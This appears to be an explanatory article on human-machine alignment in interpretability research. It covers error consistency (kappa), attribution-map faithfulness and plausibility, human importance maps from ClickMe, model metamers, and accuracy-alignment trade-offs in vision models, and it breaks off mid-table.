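# Human-machine alignment and the interpretability of models

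## What does it mean for a person and a model to reason alike?

Human-machine alignment is the degree to which a computer model reaches its decisions as a person does, using the same evidence, grouping things in the same way, and following the same steps. These models are mostly neural networks, programs that do tasks such as sorting photographs or producing text, and whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from these numbers, so interpretability researchers try to recover those reasons in a form people can use. Alignment matters to interpretability because a model that works the way people work ought to be easier for people to understand.

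Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study how minds and models resemble each other, but they have not settled on a vocabulary. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists six names for one form of this resemblance. So it helps to begin by specifying what in a person and a model can agree.

### Four kinds of agreement

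Suppose a folder holds 100 photographs of cows, 95 showing a cow on grass and five showing one on a beach, in a barn or on a road. A person recognises all 100 cows by their shape. An image classifier labels a picture "cow" whenever it contains grass, though nobody has noticed that this is its rule. The person and the classifier agree on 95 of the 100 photographs.

Agreement in outputs does not imply agreement in the evidence used, although most people who saw only that figure would guess that the two were doing roughly the same thing. The classifier still outputs "cow" when the animal is painted out of the picture, while the person still sees a cow when the grass is painted out. They agree on 95 per cent of the pictures largely because of where photographers find cows. If the pictures had included no cows on beaches, in barns or on roads, agreement would have been perfect, but the two methods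 would have had just as little in common.

Even if the classifier were repaired so that it responded only to the animal, as a person does, it might still group animals differently. It might place a black-and-white cow closer to a Dalmatian than to a brown cow, because both have dark patches on a pale coat, whereas a person would put the two cows together. Researchers study how a model organises concepts through its *representations*, the lists of numbers by which it encodes inputs internally. Partway through the network, the photograph of the cow has become a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. If that list is nearer to the Dalmatian's than to the brown cow's, the model has grouped the animals by coat. Researchers cannot read such a list out of a person's head, so they ask people which things seem alike and compare those judgments with the similarities between the model's lists. *Representational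 alignment* is the agreement between the two patterns of similarity. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) illustrates its absence with a meeting between a sixteenth-century alchemist and a modern chemist. Both could call the same lump of lead "lead" and still relate it to quite different concepts.

Steps of reasoning can differ even when everything else matches. Asked for 17 times 6, one person might add 60 and 42, while another subtracts 18 from 120. Both start with the same numbers, mean the same thing by them, and answer 102.

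Research on explanations has often treated such cases as unimportant. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) identifies the premises behind the tests that researchers apply to explanations of language-processing models. One premise, which the paper calls the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The paper states the assumption so that it can be examined, and leaves its validity for later discussion. The grass classifier is a counterexample on any collection of pictures in which every cow stands on grass. If the assumption covers all possible inputs, the classifier is no longer a counterexample, because it and the person would disagree about a cow on a beach. The arithmetic case remains one, because both methods give the right answer to every multiplication problem.

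*XChoice* (2026) measures alignment by comparing how people and language models make decisions under constraints. It fits the same kind of decision model to both sets of choices and compares the fitted weights, which express how much factors such as income or education counted. This improves on counting how often the choices match, but the weights are still inferred from choices and are only as good as the decision model that produced them.

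It is even harder to tell from outside whether a person and a model take the same steps. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) studies whether the problems that require more effort from people also require more from reasoning models, which are language models that write out working before they answer. The paper accepts Dujmović's argument that correlated behaviour in two systems does not show that they share an algorithm. It replies that the match stayed stable when the experimenters changed how much reasoning the models could do, and that a coincidence between unrelated processes should not survive such a change. This makes coincidence less likely but, as the paper concedes, does not establish that people and models take the same steps.

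The kinds of agreement differ in measurements of real models as well as in invented examples. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) scored six vision models separately on how closely they match people in the image regions they use and in the similarities they encode, and the two scores related differently to how interpretable the models were. A description of a model as "human-aligned" is therefore incomplete unless it says in what respect the model is aligned.

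### Why this is not value alignment

Most public discussion of AI alignment is about values. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes value alignment as building AI systems that share human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the value alignment literature, treats it as an iterative, two-way process between people and machines that is too broad for any simple objective to capture.

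Reasoning alike is different from having the same aims, and either can exist without the other. A swindler reasons much as his victims do, which is how he knows what they will believe, but his aims differ from theirs. Conversely, a hospital program might serve its doctors' exact aim of detecting pneumonia early, but pick out patients by a mark that one particular scanner leaves on its images.

Misunderstanding how a person pictures the world can lead to false beliefs about what they want. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants a coffee and much prefers the bakery to the fast-food place. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through an unlocked building. Alice does not know about this route, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes that she sees the city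 as it really is will wrongly conclude that she likes fast food.

The same paper turns the story into a set of small grid mazes and compares two algorithms that infer a walker's preferences from the routes taken. One assumes that the walker knows every shortcut. The other infers preferences and knowledge together. When the simulated walker did not know the shortcuts and visited the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, the algorithm that assumed full knowledge confidently inferred the wrong goal, while the joint algorithm inferred the right one. A hundred human participants who watched the same routes also took the walker's knowledge into account. So a machine that represents a situation differently from a person may misjudge what the person values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that agents with more human-like representations learned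 human value functions faster and more safely. Having human-like representations and learning human values well are separate quantities, so researchers have to measure both to find out whether they are related.

### What an explanation can get right and wrong

The most common way to explain a single decision is with an *attribution map*, which scores how much each part of an input mattered to the model's output. For a photograph, it is usually a heat map laid over the picture. An accurate map for the grass classifier would highlight the meadow rather than the cow.

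Accuracy in this sense is called *faithfulness*, a term that Jacovi and Goldberg did much to clarify. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. It is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, which in practice means that it agrees with what they would have said or expected. The map that highlights the meadow is faithful, but it is implausible to anyone who assumes that the classifier recognises animals. They would find a map that highlighted the cow's head and legs plausible, even though it would misrepresent how the classifier reached its answer.

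Such false maps can arise without any intent to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a textual explanation of each decision. The component learns to produce what people would say, and nothing in its training ties its explanations to what the model did. They also imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because its plausibility gives the judge reason to rely on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

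Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. People who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they could recognize wrong answers by the highlighted punctuation, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

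Researchers instead test faithfulness by erasing the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. For the grass classifier, erasing the meadow changes the output and erasing the cow does not, which is evidence that the map highlighting the meadow is faithful. This test is still a proxy with its own assumptions, such as that the parts contribute independently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that different proxies can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models, and it calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem. It is safer to describe explanations as more or less faithful than as simply faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something.

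*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. Someone who understands the grass classifier will predict "cow" for an empty lawn. A reader who wrongly believes that the classifier recognises cows will predict "cow" for all 100 photographs in the folder, and will still be right about 95 of them. A test of simulatability therefore has to include the beaches and the lawns, or people who misunderstand the classifier will score well.

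The *noise ceiling* is the level of agreement among people about which parts of a picture are important. It is the upper mark for a model's score when its attribution maps are compared with people's. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, gives an example using importance maps from players of an online game, who marked the parts of a picture that identify the object in it. Over 1,000 random splits of the players into two halves, the maps from one half correlated with the maps from the other at 0.66 on average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking. Dividing a model's correlation by 0.66 expresses it as a fraction of human agreement, so a raw correlation of 0.33, which looks poor, is half of what people achieve with each other.

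### The claim

These terms let us state the opening idea in a testable form. A model encodes evidence and uses it to reach a decision. An explanation method turns part of that process into a map, a list or a sentence, which a person can interpret only through human concepts and expectations. If the model's evidence and concepts resemble the person's own, that interpretation has a fair chance of being right. If they don't, the person may be unable to understand a faithful explanation, and an explanation they do understand may be false.

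*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) argues that explaining a model to a person depends on shared concepts. Its example is a photograph of a red sports car that a model has tagged "positive". A heat map over the car does not show whether the tag depends on its being a car, being red or being sporty, and each possibility leads to a different prediction about the next photograph. An explanation in words would help, but only if each word means the same to the user as the thing it labels inside the model, a condition the paper states formally. The paper distinguishes this condition from faithfulness, because an explanation that uses the reader's concepts can still misreport the model, and an accurate one can rely on concepts the reader lacks.

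*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) tested what a reader might expect of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative in sentiment. In one sentence that the model correctly classified as positive, the word "memorable" had an attribution score of 0.48 and "for" had −0.02. A reader would naturally conclude that strongly positive words have a large effect on the model's output and filler words have none. Zhou and colleagues turned this conclusion into rules and found that the rule that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48 was correct 3.1 per cent of the time. To make it hold nine times in ten, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which means little more than that such words seldom count against a positive classification. The original scores were not unusual, and the error came from what a sensible person expected them to mean.

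Part of the chain is true by definition. If a plausible explanation is one that points to what a person would have pointed to, and the model used something else, then no explanation can be both fully plausible and fully faithful. The rest is empirical, including whether models differ from people in their evidence, concepts and steps, by how much, and whether those differences cause harm. The cow example gives some reason to doubt that they do. The classifier's evidence is very different from a person's, yet an accurate heat map of it is easy to read, and the surprising mismatch makes it very useful. Anyone who sees the meadow highlighted in picture after picture will suspect that the classifier relies on it and test a picture of a cow on a beach.

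The claim looks stronger when the person and the model use different concepts. Suppose the classifier responded to a statistical pattern in texture that grass usually has, that certain carpets also have, and that no one has a word for. The heat map would highlight the same meadow, so the reader would think the classifier was responding to grass and would be surprised when it responded to those carpets too.

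Even then, the reader can sometimes understand the model. Zhou and colleagues accept that explanations are easier to understand when they match human intuition, but they point out that intuitions can change. A user may learn, for example, that punctuation unexpectedly matters to a model. Marconato and colleagues do not claim that perfect agreement on concepts is sufficient or strictly necessary. A tired or overloaded reader can misread an explanation even when its concepts are familiar, and approximate agreement on the concepts that appear in the explanations may be enough. For a classifier of ripe apples, the user and the model need to agree on "red" but not on "blue".

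After user studies in which attribution maps did not help people predict a model on a hard image task, Fel proposed two hypotheses for the failure. The first is that the models' strategies diverge too far from human reasoning, and that more human-like models would be easier to understand. The second is that the maps are inadequate because they show where a model finds its evidence but not what it finds there. Both hypotheses fit the failure equally well, but testing them requires different experiments. Models of equal accuracy can use different strategies, so a researcher can keep the kind of explanation fixed and switch to a more human-like model, or keep the model and give people a richer explanation. If people's predictions improve only with the richer explanation, the mismatch in strategies did not cause the failure.

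## Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can partly check Fel's first hypothesis, that models' strategies diverge from human reasoning, by comparing the mistakes people and models make, without examining the inner workings of either. Mistakes are more informative than correct answers, which any competent method will produce. A person who goes by outlines and a model that goes by surface texture should misidentify different pictures.

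### Counting shared errors

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called *error consistency*. It measures how much two observers agree in which items they get right and wrong, corrected for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. The observers can be two people, two models or one of each, as long as they classify the same items.

The correction matters because two accurate observers agree most of the time by chance. If their accuracies are p1 and p2, and their errors fall independently of each other, then

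expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the two observers fail on exactly the same items, 0 when their errors overlap as much as they would by chance, and negative when they overlap less.

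Suppose a person and a model classify the same 100 photographs, and the person is right on 90 and the model on 80. If their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement, meaning the share of photographs that both get right or both get wrong, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. If they share seven misses, the person alone misses three, the model alone misses 13, and both are right on the other 77. Observed agreement is then 0.84, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.38. If they share only two misses, observed agreement is 0.74 and kappa is 0.

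| Photographs both miss | Photographs both get right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 72 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 7 | 77 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Kappa for this pair cannot exceed 0.62. The person makes only ten errors, so at least ten of the model's 20 errors must be on items the person gets right. Kappa can reach 1 only when the two accuracies are equal, which makes it awkward for comparing people with models that are much more or less accurate than they are.

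Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give a more concrete interpretation of kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They treat the model as if it copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and answers independently on the rest. If the person and the model are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. If their accuracies differ, the formula includes a correction factor, and the 0.38 in the example corresponds to copying the person on about 56 per cent of the photographs.

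Kappa works badly when errors are rare. If only one observer makes errors, kappa is 0 however many there are, and if neither does, it is undefined because the formula divides by zero. In the folder of cow photographs, the person recognises all 100 cows and the grass classifier misses five, so kappa is 0, but it would also be 0 for a classifier that relied on the cows themselves and missed five. When both observers make only a few errors, kappa is defined but very unstable. If each misses one photograph in 100, kappa is 1 when they miss the same one and about −0.01 when they miss different ones.

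Klein and colleagues simulated how much data a stable estimate needs. Even with 400 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines reported in earlier work. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy near 75 per cent, never above 90. People and good models both do far better than that on ordinary photographs, so most experiments use distorted pictures.

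### What the comparisons found

The 2020 paper compared people with sixteen convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. One set contained 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these, kappa averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Kappa was no higher between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, at 0.066, but it was 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50. The networks made much the same mistakes as one another, but mostly different ones from people.

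A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger comparison, which tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images and collected 85,120 human responses. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, but their errors still differed from people's. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate than models, and more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other twelve, where models were ahead, this pattern did not appear. Models trained on very large collections tended to do best, especially CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text. A large collection was not sufficient, however, because Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was very accurate but had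 low error consistency with people.

Part of that split may come from how kappa is calculated. The highest kappa a model can reach with people rises as its accuracy approaches theirs and falls as it surpasses them, whatever strategy it uses. Klein and colleagues point out that pairs of people are also closer in accuracy than people and models are, so kappa between people should be higher to begin with. When they resampled the 2021 data to obtain confidence intervals, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than with models. The ranking of the models was less certain, since every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second in error consistency. However, the intervals account only for noise and don't correct for the mismatch in accuracy.

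Newer models are trained on web images that already include plenty of blur and noise. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore devised six distortions that are unlikely to occur in those images. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials. The best of 58 vision models matched or beat the best person, but kappa between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the new models are more accurate without being more humanlike, and that they follow different strategies from people. That may well be right, but on three of the six distortions the best model was far more accurate than the best person, which makes a low kappa partly unavoidable.

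*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) also found that people agreed with one another more than with almost any model, over a range of distortion levels. In a separate comparison that does not depend on kappa, human accuracy varied less than model accuracy across types of distortion. If a distortion lowers a model's accuracy much more than people's, the model probably relies more than people do on whatever the distortion destroys.

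Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, have had fewer tests of this kind. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave people and models six tests of reading charts and graphs. All the models fell far short of the noise ceiling, which is the best possible match to human error patterns given the human data. OpenAI's GPT-4V, now an old model, came closest when invalid answers were included.

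*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the most recent study, found a different result when it tested how models handle Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as belonging together. The strongest frontier models reached a kappa of 0.54 to 0.59 with a panel of ten people, while pairs of people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The fairer comparison is with the most typical person on the panel, who scored 0.616 against the panel, because a model's score is an average over ten people, which may be easier to match than one noisy individual. These models are therefore within the human range on this task, and considerably closer to people than any model in the 2020 study was on cue-conflict images.

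*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that blurring images at test time makes a model's errors more like people's. Blurring doesn't change the network's weights, so a low kappa may partly reflect fine detail that the model uses and people ignore.

### Pictures made to expose a difference

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) built pictures on which two models were certain to disagree. A person's judgment of such a picture must therefore differ from at least one model's. Distorted photographs, by contrast, reveal a difference only if the distortion happens to affect it.

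To make a picture that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, the researchers started with random noise, and a program adjusted the pixels step by step to raise a score. The score was the lowest of four probabilities: those that A assigned to a 7 being present and a 3 being absent, and those that B assigned to a 3 being present and a 7 being absent. A picture could go into the experiment if its score reached 0.75.

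Golan and colleagues made pictures on which two models disagreed, for every pair among nine models that recognise handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 720 of these pictures along with 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each digit was to be present. Most of the models were ordinary classifiers, which learn only to label images. When two of these classifiers disagreed, the picture often looked like meaningless texture to people, so both models were wrong. Training one of the classifiers on pictures without digits did not fix this problem. The best predictor of human ratings was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the picture. In a second experiment, with small colour photographs, the best predictor was a partly generative model. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average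 of other people's ratings did.

The plain classifiers predicted people's responses to the ordinary digits better than the generative model did. An experimenter who had tested only those images would have picked a different model as the best match to people.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for differences inside a single model. In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical. A *model metamer* is an input that differs from a natural image or sound but produces nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded the activity a photograph produced at that stage, then altered an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. Because each stage receives only what the previous one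 passes on, all later stages matched as well, and the network gave both images the same label.

If the network discards only information that people also discard when they recognise objects, people should be able to name the object in the metamer. Participants chose among 16 categories, as in the earlier experiments. For all ten standard vision models in the main tests, they did worse when the metamers were matched at deeper stages of the network. At the deepest stages, many metamers looked like noise and participants were close to guessing. Two speech-recognition networks gave the same result with sounds. Passing the test would show only that the model keeps the information people need, and it might still use information that people ignore.

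Feather and colleagues then tried several remedies. Training a network on images with misleading textures made it rely more on shape, as people do, but did not make its metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes chosen to fool it, made the metamers much easier to recognise, though people still recognised those from late stages less well than natural images. Other models also had trouble with the metamers that people could not recognise, which suggests that much of what a network discards is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, since people found metamers matched to several models at once easier to recognise.

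These tests are severe, and it is uncertain how much they matter for everyday use, since few people will ever need an explanation of why a classifier labels noise as a 7. But they show that a model can agree with people on nearly every ordinary picture and still differ greatly from them in which pictures it treats as the same.

### What mistakes cannot show

Two observers can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. In a photograph of a cow in thick fog, a person would miss the cow because the fog hides the animal, while a classifier that relies on grass would miss it because the fog hides the meadow. Image networks may be a real example, since their errors are very similar to one another's even though their metamers suggest that each network discards different information.

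Two people who use the same strategy will still differ on borderline pictures if their attention wanders at different moments, so a shared strategy does not always produce similar errors. One pair of people in the Gestalt study had a kappa of only 0.150, but it would be rash to infer that they saw in fundamentally different ways. A low kappa between a person and a model is good evidence of different strategies only when people agree much better with one another at similar accuracy.

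Kappa also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it a chair, the two count as agreeing because both are wrong. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) classifies the errors of models that describe scenes more finely, separating failing to detect an object, misidentifying it, and recognising it but leaving it out of the description. For the newest models, the experimenters told these errors apart by asking follow-up questions about what was in the picture.

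The choice of pictures can by itself create a difference between people and models. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) re-examined an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues had cropped photographs to the edge of human recognition. A tiny further crop then reduced human accuracy by 0.71 on average, but machine accuracy by only 0.14, which seemed to show that people use features that machines lack. However, these crops had been chosen by human performance. When crops were chosen by a machine's performance instead, the machine showed a fairly large drop in accuracy and people a small one.

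Even very large behavioural datasets may not identify the right model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted twenty vision models to 4.5 million human judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out. They then replaced the human judgments with artificial ones generated from each model in turn, and checked whether that model predicted them best. It did so less than 80 per cent of the time, even with millions of judgments. The fitting procedure was flexible enough that a wrong model could imitate the right one, so the model that best predicts human choices may still be the wrong account of how people make them.

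## Do people and models rely on the same evidence?

Comparing mistakes can show that a person and a model use different strategies, but not what each relies on. To find that out, researchers ask people to mark the parts of a picture that matter, combine these marks into a *human importance map*, and compare it with an attribution map for the model. The grass classifier would do badly in this comparison because people would mark the cow, not the meadow.

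### How people mark the evidence

Two games, Clicktionary and ClickMe, have produced human importance maps. In both, one player looks at a photograph from ImageNet and selects the regions that seem most important for recognising the object. Those regions appear on a blank canvas, and a second player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. Clicktionary pairs two people. In ClickMe the second player is the image classifier VGG16, so the game needs only one person at a time. Clicktionary covers 200 photographs and ClickMe covers 196,499 different ones. Each pixel's score in a map is the probability that a player selected it.

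Players mostly chose parts of the face on animals. On other objects, they chose the parts that make the object usable, such as the blade of a shovel. Fel notes that players favoured the front of an object over its whole outline, so the maps contain more information than a tracing would.

The clicks still record what people believe is important. Someone who recognises a distant cow partly by the field around it might never click on the field. ClickMe players may also learn to select whatever VGG16 recognises, which is one reason to trust the smaller Clicktionary set more.

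### Turning two maps into one score

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used both sets to compare people with 84 networks. For each network, they calculated every pixel's gradient, which is how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. They treated pixels with large gradients as important. They chose this long-established method because they could apply it to every network without special settings.

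They then compared the two maps of each photograph by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of parts and d is the difference between a part's two ranks.

Suppose a photograph has only five parts. From most to least important, people rank them head, legs, body, grass, sky, and the grass classifier's map ranks them grass, legs, body, head, sky. The ranks of the head and the grass each differ by three places and the rest match, so the sum of squared differences (Σd²) is 18 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 108/120, or 0.1.

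The final step is to average the correlations over all photographs and divide by the noise ceiling, which is 0.66 for the ClickMe players:

alignment = mean ρ between people and model / 0.66

The grass classifier's score of 0.1 becomes about 15 per cent. It scores this high, even though it relies mainly on something people almost ignore, because the two rankings agree about the less interesting parts of the picture. A low positive score is therefore weak evidence that a model shares any part of people's strategy.

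### Accuracy and alignment across 84 networks

DenseNet121 was the best-aligned network in the 2022 comparison, at 38 per cent, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8 per cent on ImageNet, was 22 per cent aligned with people, a raw correlation of about 0.15. The Clicktionary maps showed a similar trade-off.

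| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Alignment with ClickMe maps |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet33 | 63% | 22% |
| DenseNet121 | lower than ConvNeXt | 38% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.8% | 22% |

A network can be inaccurate without being human-like, as BagNet33 shows. The trade-off describes the best alignment available at a given accuracy, and many networks were less aligned than that.

Fel and colleagues also checked how well a map could score if it was the same for every photograph. They averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map, which was strongest near the centre because people's selections tend to be there, and correlated it with the ClickMe map for each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this average map.

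Fel and colleagues showed that networks can score far higher when they are trained to match people's maps. Fine speckle in the gradient maps does not fully explain the low scores, because the same trade-off appeared after Fel and colleagues shrank the maps by a factor of 16, which removes most fine detail.

It is less certain why alignment fell. Fel and colleagues point out that many ImageNet labels are wrong and that recent networks may have surpassed people on it, so some of the extra accuracy may come from shortcuts that work only on that dataset. If so, the trade-off is partly specific to ImageNet and may not apply to accuracy in general. Their comparison also covers only object recognition, and they suggest that networks trained for other tasks, such as tracing the outlines of objects, might be closer to people.

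### How people and networks use the evidence

Two observers could agree on which parts of a picture matter but combine them differently. One might recognise a cow from an ear alone, while the other needs the ear, the muzzle and the legs. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without attribution maps.

The experiment used the 200 Clicktionary photographs, half of animals and half of other things. Each picture revealed between 1 and 100 per cent of the pixels that people had marked as important, and noise covered the rest. The 199 participants had to decide whether each picture contained an animal. They saw it for 400 milliseconds and had another 150 to respond, which left little time for anything beyond a first impression. No participant saw the same photograph twice.

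The networks did the same task, and Fel and colleagues counted a response as "animal" if the network's most probable category was any kind of animal. They then plotted how accuracy rose as more of the picture became visible. People under time pressure never reached perfect accuracy, so the researchers rescaled the curves and compared how quickly each one rose. They counted a network as human-like if its curve lay close to the human curve.

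Again, the more accurate networks tended to be less human-like. A vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, needed more of the important pixels than people did. BagNet33, an inaccurate network, was the closest to people.

The winner, BagNet33, classifies a picture by adding up evidence from small patches, largely ignoring how they are arranged. People rely heavily on overall shape. This is a reason for caution, because a network can apparently produce a human-like curve using a method unlike the one people use.

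The choice of pixels also favoured people. Every picture revealed the pixels that human players had selected, so a network that relied on other pixels lost its evidence and would have looked inefficient even if it combined evidence just as people do. The cropped photographs described earlier had the same problem. A fairer experiment would also reveal the pixels that matter most to each network and test how well people do with those.

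### Does the trade-off hold for newer models?

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) repeated the ClickMe comparison with classifiers from a public library that covers about a decade of computer vision. Alignment again rose with accuracy and then fell, with the turning point at an adversarially trained Wide ResNet50. Training data and methods helped explain which models were aligned with people only among the less accurate models.

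This result extends the earlier one more than it independently confirms it, because Linsley and Serre also worked on the 2022 paper and both comparisons used ClickMe maps and gradients. The most accurate models Linsley and colleagues name are the EVA family, which includes one from 2023, so the trend may not hold for 2026 models.

They report a similar reversal in data that involve no attribution maps. Up to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks were better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Above that level, more accurate networks were worse at this. A network that predicts neural activity well does not necessarily use the same evidence, but the reversal makes it less likely that the whole trade-off is a by-product of gradient maps.

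A more recent experiment suggests that the goal of training matters as well as accuracy. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained eleven versions of the same network with different mixtures of generative training, which teaches what pictures look like, and discriminative training, which teaches only how to label them. A number called α set the balance, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). Earlier comparisons of the two approaches had usually involved networks that also differed in design, size or training data.

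Agreement with ClickMe maps was highest at α = 0.3 and lower at both extremes. With purely discriminative training, the attribution maps were scattered and fragmented. At 0.3 they concentrated on the parts of objects that people had marked, and at higher values they lost focus again. Other kinds of agreement peaked at different values of α, such as 0.8 for matching how uncertain people are about ambiguous pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that they devised their explanation for these differences after seeing the results. The experiment shows that the training objective can affect alignment, but it used small research models and so does not show how large the effect is in commercial systems.

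*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compares people's gaze with the attention weights of models that describe pictures in words. These weights set how much each region of the picture contributes as the model produces a word. The researchers tracked the eyes of 49 people who looked at 200 photographs. Some participants described the whole scene, and others described what a person in the photograph was paying attention to.

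Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models on the same data. Each combined one of two image encoders, which turn the picture into numbers, with one of two text decoders, which turn those numbers into a caption. Models with an LSTM decoder, an older design that processes words one at a time, reached 81 to 89 per cent of the agreement between people. Models with a transformer decoder, the design behind most current language models, reached 47 to 74 per cent. The transformer figures are for whichever part of the model's attention best matched people's gaze, so they may overstate the agreement for the model as a whole.

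The LSTM models' maps were diffuse and changed little between the two tasks, so their higher scores do not show that they directed their attention as people do. The correlation between the maps for the two tasks was about 0.75 for the LSTM models, 0.66 for people and about 0.35 for the transformer models, which changed their focus more than people did. A model can score well by spreading its attention over the regions where people usually look, regardless of the task.

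These percentages also cannot be compared with the ClickMe ones. The best captioning model had a raw correlation of 0.243 with people's gaze on the second task, almost the same as DenseNet121's 0.25 with ClickMe maps, yet the first becomes 89 per cent and the second 38. Christian and colleagues divided by the agreement between one individual and another, which was only 0.272, while Fel and colleagues divided by the agreement between two large groups. Averaging over a group removes much of the individual variation, so groups agree more closely than individuals do, and the same raw correlation gives a lower percentage.

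### Measures for everyday use

Someone checking a model before using it will rarely have thousands of game players to call on. A cheaper approach is to draw a region that ought to matter, such as a box around the object, and measure how much of the attribution map falls inside it. Shared Interest, a method by Boggust and colleagues, does this by keeping only the highest-scoring pixels of the map and calculating *intersection over union*:

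IoU = |H ∩ S| / |H ∪ S|

H is the set of pixels in the human region, and S is the set that the attribution map highlights. The top of the fraction counts the pixels in both sets, and the bottom counts those in either. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. A simpler measure, the Pointing Game, gives 1 if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the human region and 0 otherwise.

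Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average either measure over a whole dataset and call the result *explanation alignment*:

EA = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

Here each A is the score for one picture and N is the number of pictures. Suppose a classifier labels three photographs, each divided into 20 squares, and a cow fills six of the squares in each photograph.

| What the attribution map highlights | Squares highlighted | Squares shared with the cow | IoU | Pointing Game |
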